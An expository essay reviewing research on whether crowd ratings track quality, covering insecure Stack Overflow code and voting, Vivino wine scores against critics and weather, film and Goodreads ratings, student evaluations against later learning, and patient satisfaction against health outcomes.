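Jallow and Bugiel reran a study of C and C++ snippets that had found 11,748 with known types of weakness in data from 2018, and they found 30,254 in data from 2022. Much of the increase came from changes in method, including a newer version of the scanning software. When they used that version on both datasets, the number rose 22%, from 24,699 to 30,254. The number of snippets long enough to include grew by 29.5% over the same period, so the share with weaknesses did not rise.

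People still rarely repair the code. Of the weak C and C++ snippets, 80.6% had never been revised. Across the site, about 3.1 million posts had at least one comment that seemed to concern security, but only 98,139 of these, or 3%, also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share is probably higher because most edits have no description, and the program that searched for security-related text may also have produced many false alarms.

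### Whether reputation helps

Users with high reputations did somewhat better in Chen and colleagues' sample than the study's conclusions suggest. Of 208 answers by trusted users, 71 (34%) were insecure, while the share for everyone else works out at 47%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although some users contributed several answers, which makes a significance test less reliable. The study's introduction gives a different count for trusted users, 26 out of 72, and with so few answers the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

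Other studies found little evidence that users with higher reputations post more secure code. In Jallow and Bugiel's C and C++ data, the correlation between a user's reputation and the number of weaknesses in their code was −0.02, which corresponds to an agreement rate of about 51%. For Python, they found no significant difference in reputation between people who had posted insecure code and people who had not, as an earlier study had found.

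An Android expert in Chen and colleagues' sample posted nine insecure snippets, apparently unaware of the problem. This user had 17,700 points, which put them in the top 2% of the site's users. Points also encourage people to answer as many questions as possible. The researchers examined 103 pairs of duplicate answers, each pair posted by a single user, and found that 46 pairs did not directly answer the questions.

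### What readers look at

Scores can mislead readers only if readers pay attention to them. Van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers by Stackoverflow readers*, an experiment with 1,188 participants. They varied how detailed an answer's explanation was, its score, whether it had the accepted mark and whether its code was secure. They also analysed the reasons participants gave for their choices.

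The amount of explanation affected which answers participants chose, but the score and the accepted mark had no statistically significant effect. Participants' reasons suggested that they became confident in an answer because of how it looked, whether or not it worked or was secure.

Nearly everyone in Meister and Reinholtz's experiment followed the stars, but they had nothing else to go by, so the two results may not conflict. A programmer can read the answer, and a thorough explanation can look like evidence of competence. The lack of a significant result also doesn't prove that scores have no effect. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), by contrast, cites earlier work in which scores, reputation and the accepted mark misled people into accepting insecure advice.

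On the real site, votes determine the order of the answers, so they can also influence a reader who ignores the scores and takes the first detailed answer on the page. One answerer in Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues' survey complained that old answers rank high on Google, so people see them first, "then try and fail".

### What the votes reward

*Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) covers 59,398 answers to 3,323 questions. Answers did better in the voting if they were longer, came earlier, contained code and links, or had an author with a higher reputation. The correlations for code, links and length were small. Some of these features probably do make an answer better, since working code is usually more useful than a vague description. Being early, however, only gives an answer more time to collect votes.

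Askers seem to prefer longer answers too. In one dataset in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754. The strength of this preference depends on how many answers each question had, since a random choice between two answers would pick the longer one half the time.

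The same study had language models rank the answers, and their rankings often differed from the asker's choice. This doesn't show that the askers were wrong, because the answers to a question are often all good and the choice between them can be a matter of taste. The models' training data may also have included Stack Overflow, so their rankings are not a fully independent measure of quality.

The best evidence that votes track quality comes from *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), which measured quality by errors in the code. It concludes that the community seems to pay more attention to higher-quality solutions. Accepted answers also tended to have higher scores, but this is weaker evidence because voters can see the checkmark and may follow it. The study found more violations of coding rules in longer code, no doubt partly because longer code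 has more places for errors. If voters favour long answers and long answers contain more code, some features that win votes also bring more errors.

Votes are probably a better guide to whether code works than to whether it is secure, because askers can run the code. In Zhang and colleagues' data, askers were the group most likely to report an error message when they called an answer obsolete. A direct test would be to run the code from high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same questions and count how often each group does what the asker wanted. Counting rule violations is less direct, because the tidiness of code doesn't determine whether it solves the asker's problem.

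### Unpinning the accepted answer

Since 2013, users had been asking Stack Overflow to stop pinning the accepted answer. In 2021 the company began a project on outdated answers and surveyed users about what they wanted. Ideas from the survey included an "out-of-date" banner, labels for software versions, a "legacy" status and a process for reviewing old answers. The company also planned to use temporary prompts to ask visitors whether an accepted answer was outdated.

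According to Stack Overflow, the exercise led to two major changes: the site stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top, and it added a sorting option called Trending. Stack Overflow now sorts all answers by score by default, including the accepted answer, which keeps its green checkmark. The company offered the same change to its other question-and-answer sites.

Stack Overflow tested unpinning accepted answers before making the change permanent and reported "no negative repercussions", but that doesn't establish that visitors ended up with more correct answers. Unpinning should help where the asker accepted a poor answer and later voters preferred a better one. It can't do much for security code if the votes there are no more accurate than chance. An answer with hundreds of old votes also stays at the top even after it goes out of date.

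Trending deals with that last problem by giving recent votes more weight. In the earlier example, a correct new answer needed more than 13 years to overtake an old one with 400 votes. If, for illustration, every vote lost half its weight each year, the new answer would need a little over three years, even if all 400 votes were new at the start. Recent votes also don't measure security if the people casting them can't judge it.

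Falling activity makes old votes more of a problem. Jallow and Bugiel found that the number of new Java and JavaScript snippets had been shrinking since 2018, while a growing share of comments concerned security. They suggest that people may now take simple questions to AI tools while the remaining community keeps improving existing content. However, the decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI tools can't explain its start.

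There is little direct evidence on how voting has changed as fewer people use the site, but if voting slows, newer correct answers will take longer to overtake old ones. If both answers in the example gained votes at half the previous rate, the correct one would need almost 27 years to overtake the old one by total score. It would need a little over four years if votes lost half their weight each year.

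## Crowd scores and expert critics in wine, film and books

There is no performance test for a wine or a novel, so researchers have usually compared crowd scores with professional critics' scores. Because critics' scores are also opinions, agreement with them is weaker evidence of quality than agreement with a laboratory test.

In *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this problem by comparing scores on Vivino, the wine app, with critics' scores and with the weather in which the grapes grew, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

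### Bordeaux reds on Vivino

The researchers collected Vivino ratings of red wines from 60 Bordeaux châteaux for every vintage from 2004 to 2016. They also collected scores from six individual critics and two publications, *Decanter* and the *Wine Advocate*. Counting each château's vintage as a separate wine, they kept the 371 wines that at least three of these eight had reviewed. Half of the Vivino averages came from 73 or more ratings.

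The Vivino average had an average correlation of 0.40 with individual critics' scores, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 63%. The critics agreed more with each other, with an average correlation of about 0.57 across the 28 pairs, or an agreement rate of 69%. Jeff Leve, the critic who agreed most with all the other raters, had an average correlation of 0.63 with them.

How closely Vivino's ratings match expert scores depends heavily on the critic. Their correlation was 0.50 with the *Wine Advocate* but only 0.16 with *Decanter*. Some critics also agreed only weakly with each other. The correlation between the *Wine Advocate* and the critic Tim Atkin was 0.25, lower than Vivino's with seven of the eight critics, though only 48 wines had scores from both.

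Chance error can't explain why drinkers agreed less with critics than critics did with each other. A Vivino average pools many people's ratings, so it should contain less chance error than one critic's score. If the Vivino averages had a reliability of 0.9 and each critic's scores had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation without chance error would be 0.47 between Vivino and a critic and 0.71 between two critics, a wider gap than in the raw figures. Either the two groups differ systematically, or the critics share errors that drinkers don't.

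In *From Gurus to Geeks?*, Bazen, Cardebat and Dubois (2022) found a correlation similar to this sample's 0.40. Vivino averages and expert scores correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 for about 37,000 French reds, most of which had a score from only one expert.

### Checking both groups against the weather

Bordeaux is far enough north that a warm growing season generally gives better grapes, while rain in August can rot them. Kopsacheilis and colleagues tested whether scores followed these conditions. They compared each château's wine only with its own wine from other years, which removes the effect of a famous name.

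Vivino users' and critics' scores both moved with the weather in the expected directions. An extra degree Celsius from April to August was associated with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in the Vivino score, or about 0.15 stars, and 0.83 standard deviations in the critics' scores. Rain in August and a hot September lowered both. The researchers think the September effect may be an early sign of damage from global warming. The weather and a time trend explained about 40% of the variation in Vivino scores between a château's vintages, and just over 60% of the variation in critics' scores.

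This is better evidence than agreement between tasters, but the 371 wines in the sample cover only 13 years of weather, and the analysis uses six variables to explain the differences between those years. With so few years, one unusual vintage could change the results considerably.

The raters may also have known about the weather. Critics who taste a new Bordeaux know what kind of summer it was, and Vivino users can read the year on the label. Wine writers widely regard 2005 as a great vintage and 2013 as a terrible one, and Vivino users rated those two vintages best and worst. Some users may have tasted the difference and others repeated what they had read. A blind tasting of several vintages would show how much of the difference drinkers can taste without knowing the year.

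### Wine for tonight and wine for later

The critics had tasted these wines from the barrel, six to eight months after the harvest, when a score is largely a prediction of how the wine will develop. Vivino users drank them about seven years after the harvest on average. Young red Bordeaux is rich in tannins, which can make it harsh, and it often improves over many years. Kopsacheilis and colleagues think part of the gap between the groups arises because amateurs rate the pleasure of drinking the wine now, while critics rate its potential.

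The researchers found that Vivino scores rose with the age of the wine in all 13 vintages, but critics' early scores seem to allow for ageing already. They cite a Global Wine Score analysis, which found that critics who rescored the same wines in later years did not, on average, raise their scores.

The first part of this evidence can't separate a wine's age from the date of its review within a vintage, since a 2008 wine drunk when it was ten years old was also rated in 2018. Janssen and Ribar found that Vivino scores in general were rising by about 0.03 stars a year. In the matched sample, scores were about 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.04 stars, higher for each extra year of age. Rating inflation could therefore account for most of the apparent effect of age.

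Rating inflation probably doesn't explain everything. Newer vintages tend to have more recent reviews, so inflation alone should have raised their scores, yet Vivino users scored them slightly lower once the weather was taken into account. Critics scored newer vintages higher. That difference fits the idea that amateurs mark down wines they open too early, which is plausible anyway because few people who open a bottle at dinner are trying to predict how it would taste after more ageing.

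### How consistent are the experts?

Critics whose scores are used to measure wine quality should at least score the same wine consistently. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested this from 2005 to 2008 with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle.

Only about 10% of the judges scored all three glasses of the same wine within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. In a follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed a minimum standard of consistency for calling someone an expert, based on how far a judge's repeated scores agree beyond chance. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met it.

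This noise may help explain why Vivino scores agree even less with competition medals than with critics. Cunev, in *Crowdsourced the assessment of wine rating*, combined medals from more than a thousand competitions into an index and compared it with Vivino scores for about 85,000 wines. The correlation ranged from 0.025 for Georgian wines to 0.38 for South African wines, and was 0.18 for French wines. Cunev still concludes that crowdsourced ratings are reliable, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement rate of 56% for France. But the sample left out every wine that had never won a medal, and this narrower range of quality would have lowered the correlation.

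Hodgson's judges and the Bordeaux critics were different groups. The correlation of 0.57 between the Bordeaux critics is too high for random scoring, so they must be responding consistently to something, which could be the wine or the château's reputation.

### Tasting without the label

Blind tasting removes the influence of a wine's reputation on its rating. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings in the United States. Between them, the 506 volunteers tried 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each as bad, okay, good or great. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about the wine except its colour.

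Untrained tasters liked the expensive wines slightly less. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, the analysis predicts that they would score the more expensive one four points lower on a 100-point scale. About 12% of the volunteers had some training, such as a sommelier course, and the analysis predicts that they would score the more expensive wine about seven points higher. The estimate for trained tasters was only marginally significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger.

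Price explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. It is also a doubtful measure of quality, partly because critics affect it. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that good scores from Robert Parker, the most famous American wine critic, raised Bordeaux prices. The tastings therefore suggest that most people don't especially like what the market for fine wine rewards, but they don't show that untrained drinkers are bad at judging wine.

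Some research suggests that many people can't taste the difference between wines from good and bad years. In one experiment by Weil, people got three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and had to find the odd one out. The two wines were the same except that one came from a famously good year and the other from a bad one, and their prices differed by roughly a factor of ten. Tasters succeeded 41% of the time, while guessing would have given 33%. Those who found the odd one out were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one.

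Vivino users don't rate wines blind, and each wine's page shows a photograph of the bottle and the lowest price available online. Goldstein and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Plassmann and colleagues in which people enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it cost more. Bazen and colleagues found that Vivino averages had a larger effect on the price of French reds than expert scores did. They take this as a sign that buyers now give more weight to each other's opinions than to those of experts. It could equally mean that drinkers give higher scores to wines they know are expensive.

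If both Vivino users and Bordeaux critics enjoy a wine more when they know it comes from a grand château, that could explain part of the 0.40 correlation between them.

### Film critics and film audiences

*Dynamic Effects Among Movie Ratings, Movie Revenues, and Viewer Satisfaction* (Moon, Bergey and Iacobucci, 2010) compared critics' and the public's scores for 246 films released between May 2003 and October 2005. Professional critics on Rotten Tomatoes gave the films an average of 5.50 out of 10, while Yahoo Movies users gave them 6.89.

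If the public had added 1.4 points to every critic's score, the correlation would be perfect, so this gap doesn't mean that the two groups disagreed about which films were better. It is more useful as a clue to who was rating. Most people pay to see films they expect to like, while critics have to sit through many they would never have chosen.

Ordinary viewers also seem to become more like critics with practice. Using individual ratings from Netflix, Moon and colleagues found that people gave lower scores as they saw more films. They suggest that viewers may learn to judge films more strictly, or may watch the most appealing films first and then have to settle for others. If the second explanation is right, a viewer's average score can fall without any change in their standards.

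In the same data, a viewer's own taste strongly predicted how they would rate a film. Someone whose past ratings for a genre averaged one star higher gave a new film in that genre about 0.94 stars more, other things being equal. An extra star in the film's average among all members added only 0.09. This comparison understates how much other people's ratings help predict a viewer's own, because the analysis counted the shares of top and bottom ratings separately, and these contain much of the same information as the average. Still, one average is unlikely to be a good guide for two viewers with different tastes.

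When a sequel and an original film had the same opening-week score, the public rated the sequel about 0.3 points lower the following week. Moon and colleagues think sequels disappoint people who loved the first film. The gap could also come from a change in audience, because devoted fans tend to go in the opening week.

### Campaigns of negative votes

Some people give low scores to do harm, and their effect depends mainly on the number of honest ratings. In the film data, the number of public ratings ranged from 29 for *Eulogy* to 34,672 for *The Passion of the Christ*. Suppose thirty people agree to give one point out of ten to a film whose honest average is 6.9. The average would fall to 3.9 if the film had 29 honest ratings, but by less than 0.01 if it had 34,672.

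Unreleased works are especially vulnerable to rating manipulation because they have few or no honest ratings. Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, lets people rate a book before publication. In a discussion of the debut novelist Corrain, misshelved's *lets talk about goodreads* describes a commercial motive for abusing this. New authors compete for publicity, so a debut novelist benefits if their own book has a high rating before publication and rival debuts have low ones.

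Other attacks begin with anger at an author. Davis, who was the target of one, writes in *Do Goodreads Reviews Even Matter for Sales?* that it is very hard to tell whether these campaigns reduce authors' sales. Davis notes that a *New York Times* article on the subject gave many examples of authors whom Goodreads users had harassed or shamed, but never established how much the bad publicity affected sales.

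### Novels after a prize

A score can also fall when every rater is honest and the item has not changed. *The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovács and Sharkey, 2014) examined what happens on Goodreads when a novel wins a major award. It compared 38,817 reviews of 32 pairs of books, according to *Literary Prizes Make Books Less Popular, Study Finds* (Flood, 2014). One book in each pair had won a prize such as the Booker or the National Book Award, and the other had been shortlisted for one.

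Over the two years after the award, the winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a star while the runners-up kept theirs, according to Dawn. The books' text didn't change, so the fall can't reflect a decline in quality. Age alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the runners-up were getting older too.

University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* lists three explanations the researchers considered. A prize may attract people who don't usually like that type of book, put off readers who enjoy knowing about a book that few others do, or raise expectations too high.

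Kovács and Sharkey tested the first explanation by using each reader's past ratings of other books in the same genre to predict how that person would rate the new one. The predicted ratings were the same for future winners and losers before the announcement, but lower for the winners afterwards (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Because the predictions were based on other books, a snobbish reaction to the prize or disappointment with the winner could not have lowered them. The prize had brought in readers who were harder to please with that kind of novel.

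A prize can lower a novel's average rating without any reader changing their mind. If the novel's natural audience gives it 4.0 stars and the people who buy it because of the prize give it 3.5, the average falls to 3.75 once the newcomers make up half of the raters.

The negative effect of the prize disappeared once Kovács and Sharkey allowed for both the change in readers' tastes and the book's growing popularity. They take the effect of popularity as evidence of a backlash against fashionable books. This interpretation is less certain, because a surge in popularity may also bring in readers whose tastes differ in ways that their past ratings don't show.

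Raised expectations are harder to rule out, but a study of France's Goncourt prize, which a jury of ten literary figures awards each year, provides a useful comparison. In *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, Lagios and Méon (2021) used the jury's votes to compare winners with books that had narrowly lost. They estimated that winning raised sales by 350% and raised the chance that an Amazon review was negative by about 14 percentage points. For the average nominated book, 24% of reviews were negative. Reviews of winners and losers had not differed before the award.

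About 2,000 high-school students choose a second prize, the Goncourt des Lycéens, from the same initial list. Winning this prize also increased sales but had no detectable effect on how negative the reviews were. Lagios and Méon argue that if prizes hurt reviews by raising expectations, both prizes should have done so. They conclude that the jury's taste differs from that of the public, whose preferences are probably closer to the students'. The argument is reasonable, but the main analysis had only 15 Goncourt winners, and a students' prize may raise expectations less than the most prestigious literary award in France.

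The mismatch shrank when a book already had many reviews. Buyers could then see what people like themselves thought of it, and those who would have hated it were presumably less likely to buy it.

An average can also hide how much readers disagree. If half of a novel's readers give it five stars and the other half two, it averages 3.5, as might a book everyone found passable. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* gives *Ulysses* and *Lolita* as examples of acclaimed novels with middling Goodreads averages because they provoke strong and opposite reactions. Sponsorship also affects what people review on the site, and Hu, Diesner and colleagues (2025), in *Who Decides What is Read on Goodreads?*, warn against treating online reviews as a direct proxy for readers or books.

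### Error, purpose and audience

Repeating a measurement is the most direct way to find error. Hodgson's judges gave different scores to wine from the same bottle, so at least some of their scores were wrong by their own standards. Averaging scores from more judges would reduce this inconsistency, but it would not remove the effects of hostile votes or a shared respect for expensive labels. Those effects are also errors if the score is supposed to describe the wine or book itself.

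Critics score a Bordeaux on how they expect it to taste in fifteen years, while Vivino users score how it tasted at dinner. Both scores can be right even when they differ, and more ratings would not make them match. Kopsacheilis and colleagues suggest following the critics when buying wine to keep and Vivino when choosing a bottle for a party that evening.

The prizewinning novels are the clearest case of a change in who was rating, because Kovács and Sharkey could measure that change separately from readers' opinions of a book. Both averages are accurate, the earlier one for the people who had sought the book out and the later, lower one for the larger audience. A reader deciding whether to buy the book needs to know which group they resemble, which they can't learn from the average.

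The blind tastings are harder to classify. Trained tasters may have learned to notice qualities that others miss, in which case the untrained scores contain error. Or people who already enjoyed that style of wine may have been more likely to take a course, in which case the two groups have different tastes. Goldstein and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. Testing the same people before and after training would help settle the question.

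## Patients' and students' ratings against health and learning

Drinkers can tell whether they like a wine, but students and patients want something harder to observe, such as knowledge they can use next year or the prevention of a disease. Medical advice is a credence good and teaching is close to one, because judging either takes much of the expertise that patients and students lack. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) describes experiments at Cornell University in which students whose work had earned Ds and Fs believed it deserved a B or better. Students who misjudge their own work that badly are unlikely to know how much a teacher improved it.

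Timing makes this worse, because universities usually collect ratings in the last few weeks of a course, long before anyone knows whether the students will remember the material. Some things that help people later, like difficult homework or advice to drink less, are unpleasant at the time, so the better teacher or doctor could get the lower score.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Comparing teachers fairly is hard at most universities because strong students may seek out particular professors. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007, where students are randomly assigned to professors in compulsory courses. Everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. The mathematics professors split the marking by question rather than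 by student, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise their own students' scores.

All students, including humanities majors, had to take further mathematics, science and engineering courses that built on introductory calculus. Carrell and West could therefore judge each calculus professor by how the students did both in calculus and in the later courses.

Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get better ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The correlation between ratings and students' results in later courses was −0.31. These correlations correspond to agreement rates of about 62% and 40%, so a student who wanted to do well in the later courses would have been better off choosing the lower-rated of two calculus professors. All six rating questions that the study reports showed the same pattern, though three of the negative results were only marginally significant.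 The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Senior professors' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students, but better afterwards. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so perhaps the junior ones taught closely to it while the senior ones covered the subject more broadly. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about this, and they also suggest that students may pick up good or bad study habits from their first professor.

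The differences between professors were small. A professor who was one standard deviation better raised a student's results by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses. Effects this small are hard to estimate for individual professors. In the study's main model, the correlation between professors' effects on calculus results and on later results works out at about −0.15, and could easily be zero. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by their individual estimates, the correlation was −0.68. The model adjusts each professor's estimates towards the overall pattern, which may have exaggerated the relationship. The comparison with student ratings used the same individual estimates, so its figure of −0.31 may not be very precise either.

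The negative result also comes from a single course. In an earlier version of the study that covered all subjects, Carrell and West reported a milder finding, calling student ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement.

### Lecturers at Bocconi

In *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan. Bocconi had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a separate class for each compulsory course. In a 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated how 230 of these classes affected students' grades in later courses, after adjusting for class size, the students' ability and other differences.

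Teachers who were one standard deviation better by this measure had student ratings of overall teaching quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. When the researchers used grades in the teacher's own course instead, teachers whose students got better grades had higher ratings. Bocconi's teachers mostly marked their own students' papers, so generous marking may explain some of those better grades.

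Having the best rather than the worst teacher of a course raised students' later grades by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Braga and colleagues estimate that this improvement adds about 1.4%, or €14 a month, to a graduate's starting salary.

One alternative explanation is that students with a bad teacher work harder afterwards to catch up, which would make that teacher look effective. To check this, the researchers also controlled for each student's previous grades, and the new estimates agreed closely with the old ones. This makes the explanation less likely, though students may work harder for reasons their grades don't show.

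Braga and colleagues propose a simple model of why good teaching could lower ratings. A teacher divides the course between real teaching, which pays off only if students make an effort, and coaching for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade:

grade = m × h(effort) + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the share of real teaching, h(effort) is the grade that a student's effort would earn under real teaching alone, and c is the grade from coaching alone. Students like good grades but dislike effort, especially if they find the subject hard:

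satisfaction = grade − effort² / (2 × ability)

Bocconi grades exams out of 30. Suppose a teacher who only coaches gets every student a 24 with no effort. A demanding teacher gets an able student a 29, but the effort feels as bad as losing three points. That student's satisfaction is 26, so they prefer the demanding teacher. A weaker student gets a 25 from the demanding teacher, but the effort feels as bad as losing six points. Their satisfaction is 19, so they prefer the coach, even though the coach gets them a lower grade.

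The model implies that able students should be better judges of teaching, and ratings did match teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more students who had scored well on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. They filled in the forms before the day's lecture and were rating the whole course, so the weather shouldn't have changed the quality of what they rated. This supports the assumption that ratings partly reflect how students feel, but it doesn't show that effort is what they dislike.

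### Why older studies were more favourable

For decades, universities could cite much more favorable evidence on student ratings. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 studies of courses whose sections had different teachers but took the same exam. The average correlation between a section's rating of its teacher and its exam results was 0.43, an agreement rate of 64%. Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling which teachers they have learned the most from.

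Uttl and colleagues showed that this average depended heavily on tiny studies. Some covered only five sections, and more than a third covered ten or fewer. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 with five sections but only 0.36 with 30. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those that found a very high correlation by luck. Cohen also gave every study equal weight and averaged the correlations on a transformed scale that stretches out the high ones. Under that method, a correlation of 0.90 from five sections and one of 0.04 from 190 sections average 0.64. Weighting them by the number of sections, on the same scale, gives 0.08.

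In Cohen's data, the studies with at least 30 sections had an average correlation of 0.27. Uttl and colleagues then found 97 studies in a new search. They estimated what the correlation would be without the excess of high results from small studies, and looked separately at the 34 studies that had adjusted for students' earlier learning or ability. The adjustment matters because few of the studies assigned students at random.

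| Evidence | Learning measured in | Correlation with ratings | Approximate agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 68 studies | The same course | 0.43 | 64% |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | The same course | 0.23 | 57% |
| The same 97, corrected for small studies | The same course | 0.12 | 54% |
| The 34 that adjusted for ability, corrected for small studies | The same course | −0.06 | 48% |
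| Carrell and West | The same course | 0.36 | 62% |
| Carrell and West | Later courses | −0.31 | 40% |

Only some of these results fit the article's subtitle, which says that ratings and learning "are not related". The corrected correlation for all 97 studies was small, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.21, excluded zero. For the 34 studies that adjusted for ability, the result depends on whether the correction is applied. Without two small studies that found extreme negative correlations of −0.94 and −0.75, the average correlation is 0.20 before correction, which is clearly above zero, and −0.05 after it.

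The correction relies mainly on the largest studies, which come from few sources. Three sets of economics classes from one 2007 paper by Weinberg and Hashimoto make up 394 of the roughly 1,040 sections in the ability-adjusted group. Uttl and colleagues have good grounds for rejecting 0.43, but weaker grounds for concluding that the true figure is zero.

According to Uttl and colleagues, an earlier review, Clayson's *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* (2009), also found a weak average correlation between students' ratings and learning, 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. They consider that figure meaningless because Clayson entered Cohen's entire review as if it were one study with 35 sections.

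A critic responding on downes.ca, without access to the full article, mainly objected that failing to find a correlation is different from finding that there is none. That is true, but the last corrected estimate has an interval of −0.17 to 0.07. If the correction is right, a useful positive relationship is unlikely. The critic also asked what counted as learning. Uttl and colleagues had included only studies that used the same objective measure for every section.

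Two papers from the IDEA Center, which has its own student rating system, defend ratings more generally. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, argue that students have seen what happened in the classroom over many weeks, and that universities should use ratings as one source among several. Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, advise readers to ask whether a critical study supports its conclusion about cause and whether the result applies elsewhere. Random assignment strengthens the causal conclusions of the Air Force and Bocconi studies, but their results are less likely to apply elsewhere, since one took place at a military academy and the other followed a single year's intake at a selective Italian university.

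The studies that Cohen and Uttl combined also measured learning only in the course that students were rating, so a correlation of 0.43, even if correct, could not have shown that highly rated teachers help students in the long run. In both randomised settings, ratings correlated positively with results in the same course but negatively with results in later courses.

### Patient satisfaction and mortality

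*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults described their care over the previous year. In four questions, they reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. In a fifth, they gave an overall score from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the answers and compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter.

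In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of being admitted to a hospital were 12% higher, though they were somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. Fenton and colleagues had death records for 36,428 of the patients, 1,396 of whom died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. At any given time, the most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%).

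Sick people may rely on their doctors more and appreciate them more, which could explain the result. The most satisfied patients were also older, averaging 51 years against 44 for the least satisfied. The researchers adjusted for age, chronic diseases, self-rated health, income, insurance and previous use of care. When they left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk rose to 44%. If serious illness explained the result, one would expect the extra risk to fall. But the interval for the new figure ran from 10% to 88%, so the rise could be due to chance, and a short list of diseases can't fully capture how ill someone is.

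Brenda Sirovich, a doctor who wrote a response to the study, is quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, as saying it "raises concern" that the increase in deaths was so much larger than the increase in hospital admissions. About 11% of the patients were admitted to hospital in a year, so 12% higher odds means roughly 1.2 extra people per 100 each year, or nearly five over the follow-up period. A 26% increase in a death rate of 3.8% is about one extra death per 100 people. If unnecessary hospital care caused the extra deaths, it would have to kill about one in five of the extra people admitted. Drugs and outpatient procedures could have done some of the harm, but it seems more likely that many of the satisfied patients were already sicker in ways the survey missed.

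The study also compared satisfied patients with dissatisfied ones, rather than highly rated doctors with poorly rated ones. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that some people may tend both to feel satisfied and to seek more care, whatever their doctor does. The results therefore can't show that a patient would be safer with a doctor whom others rate badly.

### When patients ask for treatment

Patients may be more satisfied with worse care if it includes tests or treatments they asked for. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that patients often ask for tests and treatments with little or no medical benefit, that doctors frequently agree, and that patients are more satisfied when their doctors do. A patient with a viral cold may leave happier with an antibiotic, although it does nothing against a virus and can have side effects.

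Doctors' pay can add to the pressure. In another study that Fenton and colleagues cite, doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute low back pain. Good care can also mean raising subjects that patients would rather avoid, such as drug use or not taking their medicine.

But doctors don't have to give in to keep patients happy. The same article cites several studies in which patients remained satisfied after a refusal if the doctor had taken their concerns seriously. These conversations take longer, which is difficult for a doctor with a full waiting room. Satisfied patients are also more likely to follow medical advice, so satisfaction can contribute to good outcomes.

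### Hospitals

Unlike Fenton's study, comparisons of whole hospitals have often found that those with better ratings tend to have somewhat lower death or readmission rates. This doesn't prove that pleasing patients makes them healthier. A hospital with enough nurses can answer call bells quickly and also notice early when a patient is getting worse, so staffing alone could improve both the ratings and the outcomes. The ratings would still be useful to someone choosing a hospital.

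*Does Your Doctor Matter?* (Ginja, Riise and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that better hospitals also attract more patients. A hospital treats thousands of people a year, so its reputation is based on much more evidence than a single doctor's.

Patient ratings also affect hospital payments. In 2014, a standard patient survey made up 30% of American hospitals' total performance score in a federal payment programme, according to slides by Ron Hays, a researcher at UCLA. Hays disputes the idea that satisfying patients can lead to their deaths, and describes such surveys as a complement to technical measures of quality.

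### Online ratings of family doctors in Norway

Ginja and colleagues compared general practitioners' (GPs') ratings on legelisten.no, a website where Norwegians review their doctors, with the survival of patients randomly assigned to them. When a Norwegian GP retires or moves away, the health administration uses a computer to randomly reassign the patients to other local GPs who have room. The researchers followed patients aged 55 and over who were reassigned this way between 2006 and 2015, and measured each new GP's quality by how many of these patients were still alive two years later.

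The ratings were unrelated to survival. Patients can change GP twice a year, but those who switched were not noticeably more likely to move to a doctor whose patients lived longer. They tended to choose popular, experienced female doctors with a specialisation. Some may have taken these traits as signs of medical skill, while others may have felt more comfortable with such a doctor.

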